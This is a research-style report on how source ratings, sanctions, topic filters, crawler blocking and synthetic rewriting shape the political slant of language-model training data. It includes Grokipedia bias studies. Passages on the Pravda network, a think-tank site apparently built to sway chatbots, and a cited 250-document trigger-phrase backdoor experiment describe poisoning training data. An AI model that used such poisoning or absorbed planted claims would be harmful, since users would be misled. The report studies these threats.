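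A site could therefore fail the criterion on false content and still pass with 78 points by meeting the other eight, though it would probably fail some of those too. It is more troubling for a training corpus that an accurate site can fail. An accurate news site in a country that jails journalists might hide the names of its writers, managers and owners, which would lose it 17.5 points. If it also published no corrections and mixed reporting with opinion, it would score 57.5 and fail.

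Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller American organisation, rates outlets for political bias and for factual reporting. Its factual scale runs from 0, for an outlet that is always factual, to 10. According to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022), the raters review at least ten headlines and five stories from each outlet. If one in ten of an outlet's stories contained a serious error, a random sample of five would include no such story 59% of the time. Raters will find errors more often if they look for doubtful stories or count failed fact-checks.

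### How far the raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 sites. Correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters broadly agree about which sites are better. They agree less about where an outlet belongs on the scale, as these scores show when converted to a range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

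| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers | Lasser's compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| HuffPost | 0.83 | not rated | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

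A developer who removed sites scoring below 0.60 would keep Fox News using Ad Fontes Media's ratings but remove it using Media Bias/Fact Check's, though the two scores are almost identical. Common Dreams, a progressive site, would pass on both ratings, but the fact-checkers scored it near the bottom of their scale. Of the sites each rated, the fact-checkers scored 80% below 0.60, while Ad Fontes Media scored 29% below it. Part of that gap is because the fact-checkers rated only 60 sites, most of them poor.

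Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into one score, which captures about 68% of the variation in the underlying ratings. Averaging reduces the effect of one rater's bias but preserves any bias that all the raters share. If every rater trusted established newspapers too much, their ratings would still correlate strongly. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the raters share a standard, but weaker evidence that the standard is accurate.

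One of the six sets lists only unreliable sites, and the researchers gave every site missing from it a perfect score of 1. These included What Does It Mean, a conspiracy site that the fact-checkers scored at 0. Every block list has the same weakness, because sites that nobody has reviewed pass along with the good ones.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

Some American officials regard source ratings as political censorship. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and later its chair, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. On 20 May 2025 the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and communications. The FTC has said it is investigating whether advertising companies used lists of unsuitable publishers to coordinate where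 they placed ads. Such coordination could break competition law whether or not the ratings are fair.

That September the FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that in effect stop Omnicom from using NewsGuard. In its complaint against the FTC, NewsGuard (2026) alleges that the commission added this condition at the urging of Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard rating.

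NewsGuard denies that it gives conservative outlets lower scores because of their politics. In a petition to the FTC, NewsGuard (2026) pointed out that it rates Fox News above the liberal channel MSNBC. The score that Lin and colleagues combined from other raters' assessments reverses that order, with MSNBC at 0.59 and Fox News at 0.53. Neither ranking settles whether NewsGuard is biased. If conservative outlets score lower on average, the raters may dislike their politics or the outlets may make more errors. To find out which, someone would have to check the accuracy of a sample of stories without knowing who published them.

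U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for journalism protected by the First Amendment. In April the agency settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. They may no longer steer clients' money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or adherence to journalistic standards, unless the client explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for records because the settlement had made it unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made the harm worse, but a judge refused a preliminary injunction, finding that the company had not shown irreparable harm.

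NewsGuard appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the court questioned the company's lawyer about what harm the FTC had done. No ruling had appeared by early December.

The settlements bind advertising companies, not AI developers. But their wording treats a judgment about whether news is true as a viewpoint, and a developer defending a source list would want to keep the two separate. NewsGuard's licence let Lin and colleagues publish only five example ratings, so a developer under the same terms couldn't publish the block list it had used.

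### Sanctions and the Pravda network

The European Union began banning Russian state media in March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Companies in the EU may not broadcast or distribute content from RT, Sputnik and a growing list of other outlets. RT's French branch challenged the ban, but the EU's General Court upheld it that July. The ban covers everything an outlet publishes, including accurate articles.

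A sanctions list is harder to maintain when the publisher keeps creating sites. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed what researchers call the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 sites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. By one estimate the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and several groups have concluded that it mainly targets AI systems rather than human readers. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that when ten leading chatbots were asked about the network's false claims, they repeated them in about a third of their answers. Some chatbots search the web before answering, so that test can't show whether the claims came from training data.

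DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined the training data more directly. It found material in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, from RT and from Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. A major open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, could reproduce some of this text almost word for word. That is good evidence that the model trained on the text or copies of it, but it doesn't show that the model would endorse the claims in answer to an ordinary question.

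DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. The attack made the models produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. Changing what a model says about a war covered by millions of other pages in its training data is a different and probably harder task.

Sanctions also reflect a government's choice of opponents. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (October 2026) describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 reports within two days. An advertising firm created it with Israeli government money, apparently to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. A block list based on the EU's media sanctions would miss this site because those sanctions target Russian outlets.

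### TildeOpen's filter for Russian text

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, trained a 30-billion-parameter base model for 34 European languages, with particular attention to those that large American models handle badly. To keep Russian state propaganda out of the corpus, Tilde did more than block sites. The team believed that nobody had filtered training data in this way before.

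The program first filtered by domain, removing sites on public and custom lists of disinformation sources, including outlets under EU sanctions and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. When the team examined the remaining Russian text, it still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The team read the keywords for each cluster and deleted the clusters about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects.

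This removed about 5% of the Russian documents and left about 77.5 billion tokens. If the deleted documents were of average length, the team removed around four billion tokens, which is more than it had in Macedonian.

Bergmanis and colleagues justify the deletion by pointing to legal limits on what Russians can write. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has carried a sentence of up to 15 years, and Russia widened its ban on "LGBT propaganda" at the end of that year. Text from Russia on these subjects therefore leans towards the government's position because the law suppresses other views. The team did not delete text on these subjects in its other languages, arguing that people writing in those languages can disagree in public.

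The team argues that censorship has distorted the collection as a whole, so counting pages gives a poor picture of what Russian speakers think. This argument doesn't require showing that each deleted document is false. The team is right about the distortion, and its reasoning would apply equally to other countries that punish dissent. Turkey has prosecuted writers for describing the killing of the Ottoman Armenians as genocide, yet the team applied no similar filter to the Turkish text in the corpus.

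### Legal duty and editorial choice

Bergmanis and colleagues call compliance with the EU and Latvian restrictions "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". That defence covers only part of their filtering. Somebody at Tilde also chose the public and custom lists of disinformation sites that the domain filter used, and no law required the company to delete a topic.

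Even the legal part is less certain than it sounds, because the EU's 2022 regulation prohibits broadcasting the listed outlets' content or helping others to broadcast it, but doesn't mention training a model. The case for applying it to training is stronger if a model can reproduce articles nearly verbatim, as DFRLab found, and weaker if the model has only learned grammar and vocabulary from them. The team also says the Latvian regulator's decisions bind the whole EU, which is a broad claim about a national body.

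A developer has an incentive to describe an editorial choice as a legal duty, because it can then shift responsibility to a legislature. Tilde deserves some credit for publishing its topic filter and the reasons for it, which gives critics something specific to dispute.

### Whether a topic filter removes falsehoods or a subject

A topic model groups documents by vocabulary, regardless of the side they take. A Russian official's speech on the "special military operation" and a report on Russian war crimes would share many place names, weapons and military units, so they could easily end up in the same cluster, and Tilde's filter would then delete both. Meduza, an independent Russian-language news site, has published from Riga since 2014 to escape pressure in Moscow. Russian law suppresses the kind of war reporting it publishes, and a filter on war and geopolitics would probably remove much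 of it too. Memoirs of Stalin's camps and health advice to gay Russians are also kinds of text that Russian law suppresses and a topic filter would probably remove.

So the filter removes a subject, along with whatever falsehoods people had published about it. The team doesn't report how many of the deleted documents contained propaganda. It would have needed to read a sample to find out, as in the audit of rejected pages in the previous section. A matched-pair test would not reveal the problem, since the filter would delete both texts in every pair about the war and appear even-handed. The test would have to pair a Russian text with its German translation, because the filter would delete the Russian version and keep the German one.

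A defender of the filter could reply that the corpus still covers the subject in 33 other languages. A model can transfer what it learns in one language to another, so it may still be able to answer questions in Russian about the siege of Mariupol. Each wrongful removal then does less harm than it would in a corpus with only Russian text. Reading billions of words to separate propaganda from reporting would also have been expensive for a small company. This reply works better for facts than for the experience and opinions of Russian speakers, who include large communities in Latvia and Ukraine.

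Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge part of this loss when they say that heavy filtering of Russian may leave the model without some "societal and cultural nuances", for example from discussions on forums. They did not test the model for political bias. They say that no suitable test exists for most of their languages and that translating American tests would give misleading results. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Training a second model on the unfiltered data for comparison was too expensive, so nobody knows whether the filter changed the model's answers about the war.

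Predicting a model's behavior from the choice of its training data is risky. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared four models built from the same base model but further trained for different language communities. They asked each model about ten wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English, including the status of Crimea and denials of atrocities at Bucha. Contrary to what most people would have predicted, when asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian speakers resisted Russian disinformation least, and the model adapted for Russian speakers rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and the differences arose after pretraining.

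### When publishers withdraw

Publishers also decide which sources reach a model. A website can post a file called robots.txt that lists which pages automated crawlers may visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, though earlier research found that the major AI crawlers mostly comply. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to sort them.

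Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figure for reputable sites was 23%. The gap persisted among sites with similar traffic outside the top 10,000 or so, so popularity doesn't fully explain it.

Common Crawl's crawler matters most for open corpora. By May 2025, 48% of the reputable sites blocked it, compared with only 3% of the misinformation sites. Suppose a crawl starts with 1,000 reputable sites and 200 misinformation sites, about the ratio in the study. If the crawler obeys every block, 520 reputable sites and 194 misinformation sites remain, and misinformation's share of sites rises from 17% to 27% without anyone at an AI company deciding what is true. The effect on text could be larger or smaller, since some sites publish far more than others.

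Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training corpus. Some sites also refuse crawlers at the server, whatever their robots.txt file says. The two groups differed less in this respect, with about a quarter of each appearing to block Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot. Publishers that bar crawlers may still sell their archives, as News Corp and the *Financial Times* have done to OpenAI. A rich developer can therefore buy some of the missing journalism, while a university team that depends on Common Crawl cannot.

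### State media in the web crawl

An October 2026 study of government-backed news clearly shows the withdrawal of publishers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and its multilingual successor, two corpora built from Common Crawl. About half of the articles in this collection, called WorldStateMedia, are repeat captures, leaving 58 million distinct ones.

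"State media" here includes the BBC as well as RT. The researchers took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control, and reduced its seven grades to two, controlled and independent. The labels describe who can direct an outlet, not how accurate it is.

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, after peaking at about 0.6% in early 2017. Controlled outlets therefore grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages.

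| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the crawl was only slightly larger in 2025 than in 2013, but independent outlets had almost vanished from it. The change came in two steps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From late 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold, which Li, Haider and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. A developer who combines many years of snapshots keeps the older independent pages, but those can't cover a dispute that began in 2025.

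State Media Monitor reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled in 2025. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America report from 2013 counts as controlled. With those labels, the United States supplied about 9.2 million controlled English pages, more than Russia's 8.3 million. The controlled share still rises steeply with the 2022 labels, from 33% to 82%, so the overall trend doesn't depend on the reclassification.

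A developer whose block list excluded "controlled" outlets would have kept Voice of America's archive under the old labels and lost it under the new ones, although the articles were the same. The CDC's vaccine page posed the reverse problem for an allow list.

Blocking controlled outlets would also affect some languages far more than English. State media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets. The label covers both China's official outlets and Radio Free Asia, which reported in Uyghur on China's detention camps. Filtering by it would remove both the Chinese government's account and one of the main sources contradicting it. In Belarusian, state media makes up 7.8% of pages, and in Māori 6.8%, all of it from independent broadcasters.

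### Two accounts of Crimea

Li, Haider and colleagues used Crimea to examine how rival state media describe the same dispute. Russia seized the peninsula from Ukraine in 2014 and annexed it after a referendum that the UN General Assembly declared invalid. In English, one Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Both sentences are correct about who took control, so a filter that checked only that fact would admit both. The outlets disagree about whether the transfer was legitimate, and their choice of verbs reflects this.

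The researchers analysed about 216,000 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets and about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99% of the factual statements on most of the Crimean topics, including the referendum and the Black Sea Fleet. Coverage in the two countries' own languages was more balanced. Removing Russian state media would correct the imbalance in English, but it would also remove most of what this collection contains on how Russia justifies the annexation to foreigners. A model needs that material to explain the dispute.

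The researchers then tested whether supplying state media articles along with a question can sway a model's answer. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked in the claimants' languages and supplied articles from the claimants' state media. This method, called retrieval, leaves the model's training unchanged, so it provides only indirect evidence about pretraining.

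When researchers gave a model articles only from the country whose language the question was in, its answers moved towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest with articles in English, written mainly for foreigners. When the researchers mixed articles from all the claimants, the answers became more consistent across languages. This gives developers some reason to prefer a balanced set of partisan sources to a single one, though training on such articles may not have the same effect.

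The mixture did not make the models more accurate by the study's measure. State media lowered "factuality" in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, while retrieving from Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. But the researchers defined factuality as agreement with Wikipedia about which country controls a territory, so a model that had just retrieved from Wikipedia had a clear advantage. Wikipedia is a sensible reference for who governs Crimea today, but it can't settle who ought to govern it, and a model that changes its answer after reading both governments' media may be answering the second question.

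## Writing and rewriting training text with models

Developers use filters and source lists to choose among existing texts. They can also have a model write new training text, because good web pages are scarce or because people have published too few exercises and explanations. Developers then influence how the corpus describes a dispute, as well as which documents it contains.

### Rephrasing and generation

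*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two main methods by training more than 1,000 small models at Meta. One open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, generated most of the synthetic text.

The researchers sampled unfiltered pages from Common Crawl and instructed the model to rephrase each one. In one instruction, they asked for a full article with the same content "in high quality English language as in texts on Wikipedia". In another, they asked for questions and answers covering everything on the page. They discarded outputs that were far too short or too long, then mixed the rest with ordinary web text.

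The model generated new text in two steps. It first read a web page and wrote an outline for a ten-chapter textbook on the page's subject, aimed at schoolchildren, college students, experts or the general public. It then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, often with exercises and answers. Without the original page, it had to fill any gap in the outline from its own training.

The samples in the paper's appendix show how errors arise. On one web page, a seller claimed that a cooling unit for a Porsche had 35% more cooling area than any rival product. The Wikipedia-style version repeats the claim as fact and adds that the part is "an ideal choice" for people who want better performance. The question-and-answer version gives the original unit's cooling area as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", which is nonsense because they are the same unit. A sample textbook outline about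 the Baltimore Orioles lists the Gulf Coast League, a baseball league, as one of the team's two training fields, and a chapter based on that outline could easily repeat the mistake.

Kang and colleagues judged each mixture by how well the resulting model predicted unseen text from sources such as Wikipedia, court opinions and scientific papers. With large amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text alone, and training on textbooks alone was notably worse. The best share of rephrased text was usually about 30%, and the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller training runs.

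Text generated by a model with 8 billion parameters worked better than text from one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better, and its Wikipedia-style articles were consistently less useful. Developers therefore have good reason to rewrite much of a corpus but little reason to pay for a larger model that knows more. The test measured prediction rather than factual accuracy, and the study did not include an audit for bias.

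Rephrasing is also cheaper. Datology AI, which sells data curation, found that summarising web pages worked almost as well as a much more expensive method that generates text from seed topics.

### Where a viewpoint can enter

A viewpoint can enter synthetic text through the seeds, the instructions, the generating model's positions, or the check that accepts or rejects the output.

The seeds are the pages or topics the model works from. If most of the seed pages on rent control come from landlords' associations, faithfully rephrased text will mostly take the landlords' side. Seeds also determine which disputes the synthetic text covers.

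Instructions can change a document's viewpoint even when they don't mention politics. Kang and colleagues told the model to write a Wikipedia-like article whether the original page was a product page, a polemic or anything else. They also asked for a long article with complete details, and the results averaged about 550 tokens. The café owner's post about the minimum wage has only 41 words, so the model would have to supply most of an average-length article itself.

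The content a model supplies depends on its own positions. A model writing a textbook chapter about Crimea must choose between "annexed" and "rejoined", and decide which events to describe first. Rephrasing leaves the model fewer such choices because the source's author has already made many of them, though the model may still soften a claim that it learned to treat as doubtful.

Kang and colleagues checked little beyond length, so an article could pass regardless of what it claimed. A stricter developer might have a second model check the facts, but models can be poor fact-checkers, and one trained on data similar to the first model's may accept the same errors. If the second model also flags unfamiliar opinions as errors, the check will remove even faithful rephrasings of them.

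### A tenant's complaint as an encyclopedia article

Consider this invented blog post:

> Greedy landlords are bleeding this town dry. I think a rent cap is the only thing that will keep families like mine in their homes. My neighbour's rent went up 30% last spring and she had to move in with her sister. The property lobby says caps make landlords sell up, but they would say that.

A model told to write like Wikipedia might produce something like this, which is also invented:

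> Rent control limits how much landlords may charge. It is an important tool for keeping families in their homes. In recent years, tenants have faced rent increases of up to 30%, forcing many to move. Critics in the property industry argue that rent control leads landlords to sell, although others dispute this.

| Original | Rewrite | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "I think a rent cap is the only thing that will keep families like mine in their homes" | "an important tool for keeping families in their homes" | The hedge and the speaker disappear. The claim is weaker but now reads as fact. |
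| "My neighbour's rent went up 30%" | "tenants have faced rent increases of up to 30%, forcing many to relocate" | One person's experience becomes a trend. |
| "The property lobby says caps make landlords sell up" | "Critics in the property industry argue that rent control leads landlords to sell" | The attribution stays. |
| "They would say that" | "although others dispute this" | A jibe about motives becomes a report of disagreement. |
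| "Greedy landlords are bleeding this town dry" | Omitted | The abuse disappears, along with the clearest sign that a partisan wrote the text. |

The rewrite is calmer but less fair in presenting the tenant's opinion as a fact and the landlords' argument as something critics say. Some evidence supports each view. Rebecca Diamond and colleagues found in 2019 that rent control in San Francisco helped tenants stay in the city and led affected landlords to cut the rental housing they offered by 15%.

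A quality classifier would probably score the rewrite above the original, since putting pages into Wikipedia's style tends to raise their scores. The developer could reduce the damage by telling the model to keep every hedge, attribute every opinion to the person who holds it and add no facts. A faithful version would begin "A tenant argued that a rent cap was the only way to keep local families in their homes." The training text would still be partisan, but it would at least attribute the view to the tenant.

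### SYNTH and Wikipedia's vital articles

The French company Pleias built an entire pretraining corpus from synthetic text, described in *SYNTH* (2025). The seed texts were the roughly 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers list as vital to any encyclopedia, plus material in specialised fields such as law and physics. Small models trained for the purpose turned these texts into questions and answers, editing tasks, conversations and creative writing. About a fifth of the corpus is in languages other than English.

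Pleias trained two very small models on fewer than 200 billion tokens of this text. The larger, Baguettotron, has 321 million parameters and achieved the best results for its size on standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic and finding facts across documents. Pleias estimates that comparable models used 10 to 50 times as much data. These results strongly support choosing a small set of good seeds, at least for small models that answer exam-style questions.

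Basing the text on Wikipedia also lets critics look for the cause of a slanted answer in the source, which is rarely possible with an ordinary web corpus. Pleias designed the process so that readers could trace each factual claim to an article, and it released the seeds.

However, Wikipedia's account of a dispute then carries far more weight than it would in a web crawl. That account matches the expert consensus on the Armenian genocide. But research on minimum wages is divided, and many exercises could be based on a few articles' summaries of it, with no op-eds or competing reviews in the corpus to balance them.

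Pleias's method of generating reasoning could make a Wikipedia article's account of a contested topic look more certain. Pleias often gives the generating model the answer first, and the model then writes out a chain of reasoning as if the answer were still unknown. This works well in arithmetic, where a program can verify the result. On a contested claim, it would produce an argument that seems to reach the article's conclusion independently. Pleias used formal checks and model judges to discard poor reasoning, but those steps don't test whether a fair-minded opponent would accept the starting point. It also built some of its tests from the same Wikipedia articles, so a model that repeated an article's mistake would score as correct.

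### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

On 20 June 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained too much "garbage". The Decoder noted that he had earlier accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". Soon after the announcement, he asked X users to supply "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true.

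That September, Musk said Grok would carry out such a rewrite by examining a Wikipedia page, book or website, deciding what was true, partly true, false or missing, and writing a corrected version. Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presented this as a plan for cleaning training data, while Fortune (2025) presented it as how Grok handles its sources. Under either reading, one model decides what is an error, writes the corrections and judges whether the text is complete.

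Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and now has more than six million. Musk had promised a propaganda-free alternative to Wikipedia. Many of the original articles were adapted from Wikipedia, whose licence allows this.

Nobody has shown that xAI trained a model on Grokipedia or on a rewritten corpus of human knowledge. In July 2026, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, listed more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The company said its data came mainly from publicly available internet sources and confirmed that it also used synthetic data from its own models. In an August update under its new name, SpacexAI (2026) identified Grok 4.3 as one of those models and said that some synthetic data filled gaps in subjects, languages and tasks where specialised material was scarce.

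Neither disclosure mentions Grokipedia or the rewriting plan. This omission is weak evidence that xAI dropped the plan, because the listed category "internally generated data" could include a rewritten encyclopedia. The company's crawler could also have collected Grokipedia's pages from the public web.

Other AI systems use Grokipedia when they search the web. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, cite a count of about 356,000 references to it in AI systems' answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. These citations don't show that OpenAI or Google trained on the site, but anyone building a corpus from a recent crawl could include its articles unintentionally.

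DiResta and Robertson also found that Grok often reviewed its own edit requests. Readers can suggest edits, which Grok approves or rejects, but automated systems under Grok's name had submitted 57.8% of the requests in their sample. The reviews stopped around 24 April 2026. More than a month after SpaceX listed its shares in June, its Grokipedia page still didn't mention the listing. Editing had resumed by 1 October, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).

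### How Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared almost all of Grokipedia's first version with Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and cited many more sources, of both high and low quality. Grokipedia also cited people's conversations with Grok, so a claim Grok had made in a chat could be used as a source for an article.

According to a preview of the results on the news site Indicator, one group of questionable sources supplied 6.0% of Grokipedia's citations, twice their share on Wikipedia. Ratings by Wikipedia's editors are an unfair basis for this comparison, because those editors avoid the sources they have rated badly. But Grokipedia also appeared to rely too heavily on poor sources when judged by ratings that Lin and colleagues combined from several outside groups.

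A wider search can still be useful. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, says Grokipedia found details in obscure parts of the web that Wikipedia's editors could learn from.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world, using four models to rate each article's neutrality. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. The articles rated as biased more often favoured the politician than opposed them.

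The percentages depend heavily on the judge. Claude rated only a quarter of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, although Grok's ratings showed the smallest difference. The researchers had based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. They didn't check the ratings against human judgments.

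Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. Wikipedia's articles showed no significant effect of this kind, but they were slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration. Wikipedia is therefore a useful comparison but not a neutral baseline.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) measured the political lean of biographies of 1,614 current and former American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the writer supported conservatives and the probability that the writer supported liberals. A biography's lean is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia's version of the sentence calls him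 "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's estimate that the writer supported conservatives was near zero for the Wikipedia sentence and near one for the Grokipedia sentence.

In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats' biographies, whose average lean barely differed between the two sites. The pattern looked much the same in November, after xAI had apparently rewritten part of Grokipedia.

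For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers compared these shifts with a standard score based on voting records, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal members to 1 for the most conservative. In November, the average shift followed this line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The biography of a Republican with a voting score of 0.5 would move 0.18 to the right, and that of a Democrat at −0.5 would move 0.05 to the left. The predicted shift is zero near a score of −0.3, so biographies of moderate Democrats tend to move right and those of more liberal Democrats tend to move left. On Grokipedia, a biography's lean rose about twice as steeply with the politician's voting score as it did on Wikipedia.

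Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no significant extra shift, so this result doesn't fit a simple account in which Musk's model favours his allies. Grok may instead describe each politician as that politician's supporters would. However, the classifier can't fully distinguish taking a side from describing one, and it may mistake a longer account of a conservative's positions for support.

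### Whether rewriting narrows the range of views

A model trained on another model's text can inherit its preferences and strengthen them. One way this could happen is through the setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours likely words. Kang and colleagues generated their text at a temperature of 0.7. At that setting, the odds between two possible words change as follows:

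new odds = (old odds)^(1/0.7)

Suppose a model has learned to call a law "rent control" 70% of the time and "rent stabilisation", a term many supporters prefer, 30% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, it would write "rent control" 77% of the time. If a second model learned exactly those proportions and generated text in the same way, the figure would rise to 85%, and with a third model it would reach 92%. "Rent stabilisation" would disappear in the fourth round, because Kang and colleagues also used a setting that drops the least likely words.

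Mixing in human writing largely prevents this. If each new corpus is 30% synthetic and 70% human text with the original proportions, the share of "rent control" in the corpus settles at about 73%. The calculation assumes the model chooses its words freely. When it rephrases a page, the page's wording should slow the drift further.

Experiments have found similar effects, though mostly in wording. Kang and colleagues found that their synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text. They trained models on it for only one round, and rephrased text did not reduce performance. A 2025 review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, cites work by Guo and colleagues showing that training on synthetic text makes a model's output less diverse.

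In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Ze Wang and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2, each time on news text written by the previous version. The model's continuations of news articles leaned right at first and moved further right with each round. Keeping some of the original human text in the training data reduced the effect. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so the experiment shows that slant can grow but not how much it would grow in a modern corpus.

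Rewriting may also make texts less alike. Koch and Posztos found that biographies of conservative and liberal politicians differ more in political lean on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, although one might expect a single author to make them more similar. But they compared finished articles, to which Grok had added sources and new material, so rewriting alone may not explain the difference.

Most of the research that Sourati and colleagues review concerns what happens when people write with chatbots or ask them for opinions. Style has become more uniform on Reddit and in scientific papers as chatbots have spread, and college essays written by models resemble those of wealthier applicants. Some of this text will enter later web crawls, but these studies can't show what happens when a developer rephrases a corpus. A loss of personal style also doesn't necessarily mean a loss of opinions.

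There is therefore little direct evidence about viewpoints in synthetic pretraining text. A developer could collect some without training a new model, by having an existing one rephrase a few thousand opinion pieces from both sides of a dispute, several times each. A politically mixed panel could then read the originals and the rephrased versions without knowing which was which, and record which side each text took, how strongly, and whether it still attributed each opinion to someone.

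## Measuring whether training data moves a model's positions

A developer can filter a corpus without changing a model's answers. The model may learn a removed argument from the remaining pages, or post-training may determine how it responds. To find out whether a filter made a difference, the developer has to compare models trained with and without it.

### The ideal experiment

The clearest test would compare models trained alike except for one filter. For example, a team that wants to know whether its quality classifier affects a model's position on the minimum wage could train one model on text that passed the classifier and another on unfiltered text from the same crawl. Both models need the same design and the same number of tokens, or the team will also measure the effect of extra training.

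Two models trained on identical data differ slightly because training starts from random numbers, so the team trains each version several times. Suppose three models trained without the filter support a higher minimum wage in 52%, 55% and 58% of their answers, and three trained with the filter do so in 44%, 47% and 50%. The averages differ by eight points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. If the team had trained only one model of each kind, it might have compared 52% with 50% and concluded that the filter had almost no effect.

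The team also has to ask each question in many wordings. A model that agrees with "The state should raise its minimum wage" 70% of the time and with "The state should not raise its minimum wage" 60% of the time may tend to agree with statements rather than support the increase. Its support for the increase is 70% under the first wording and 40% under the second, an average of 55%.

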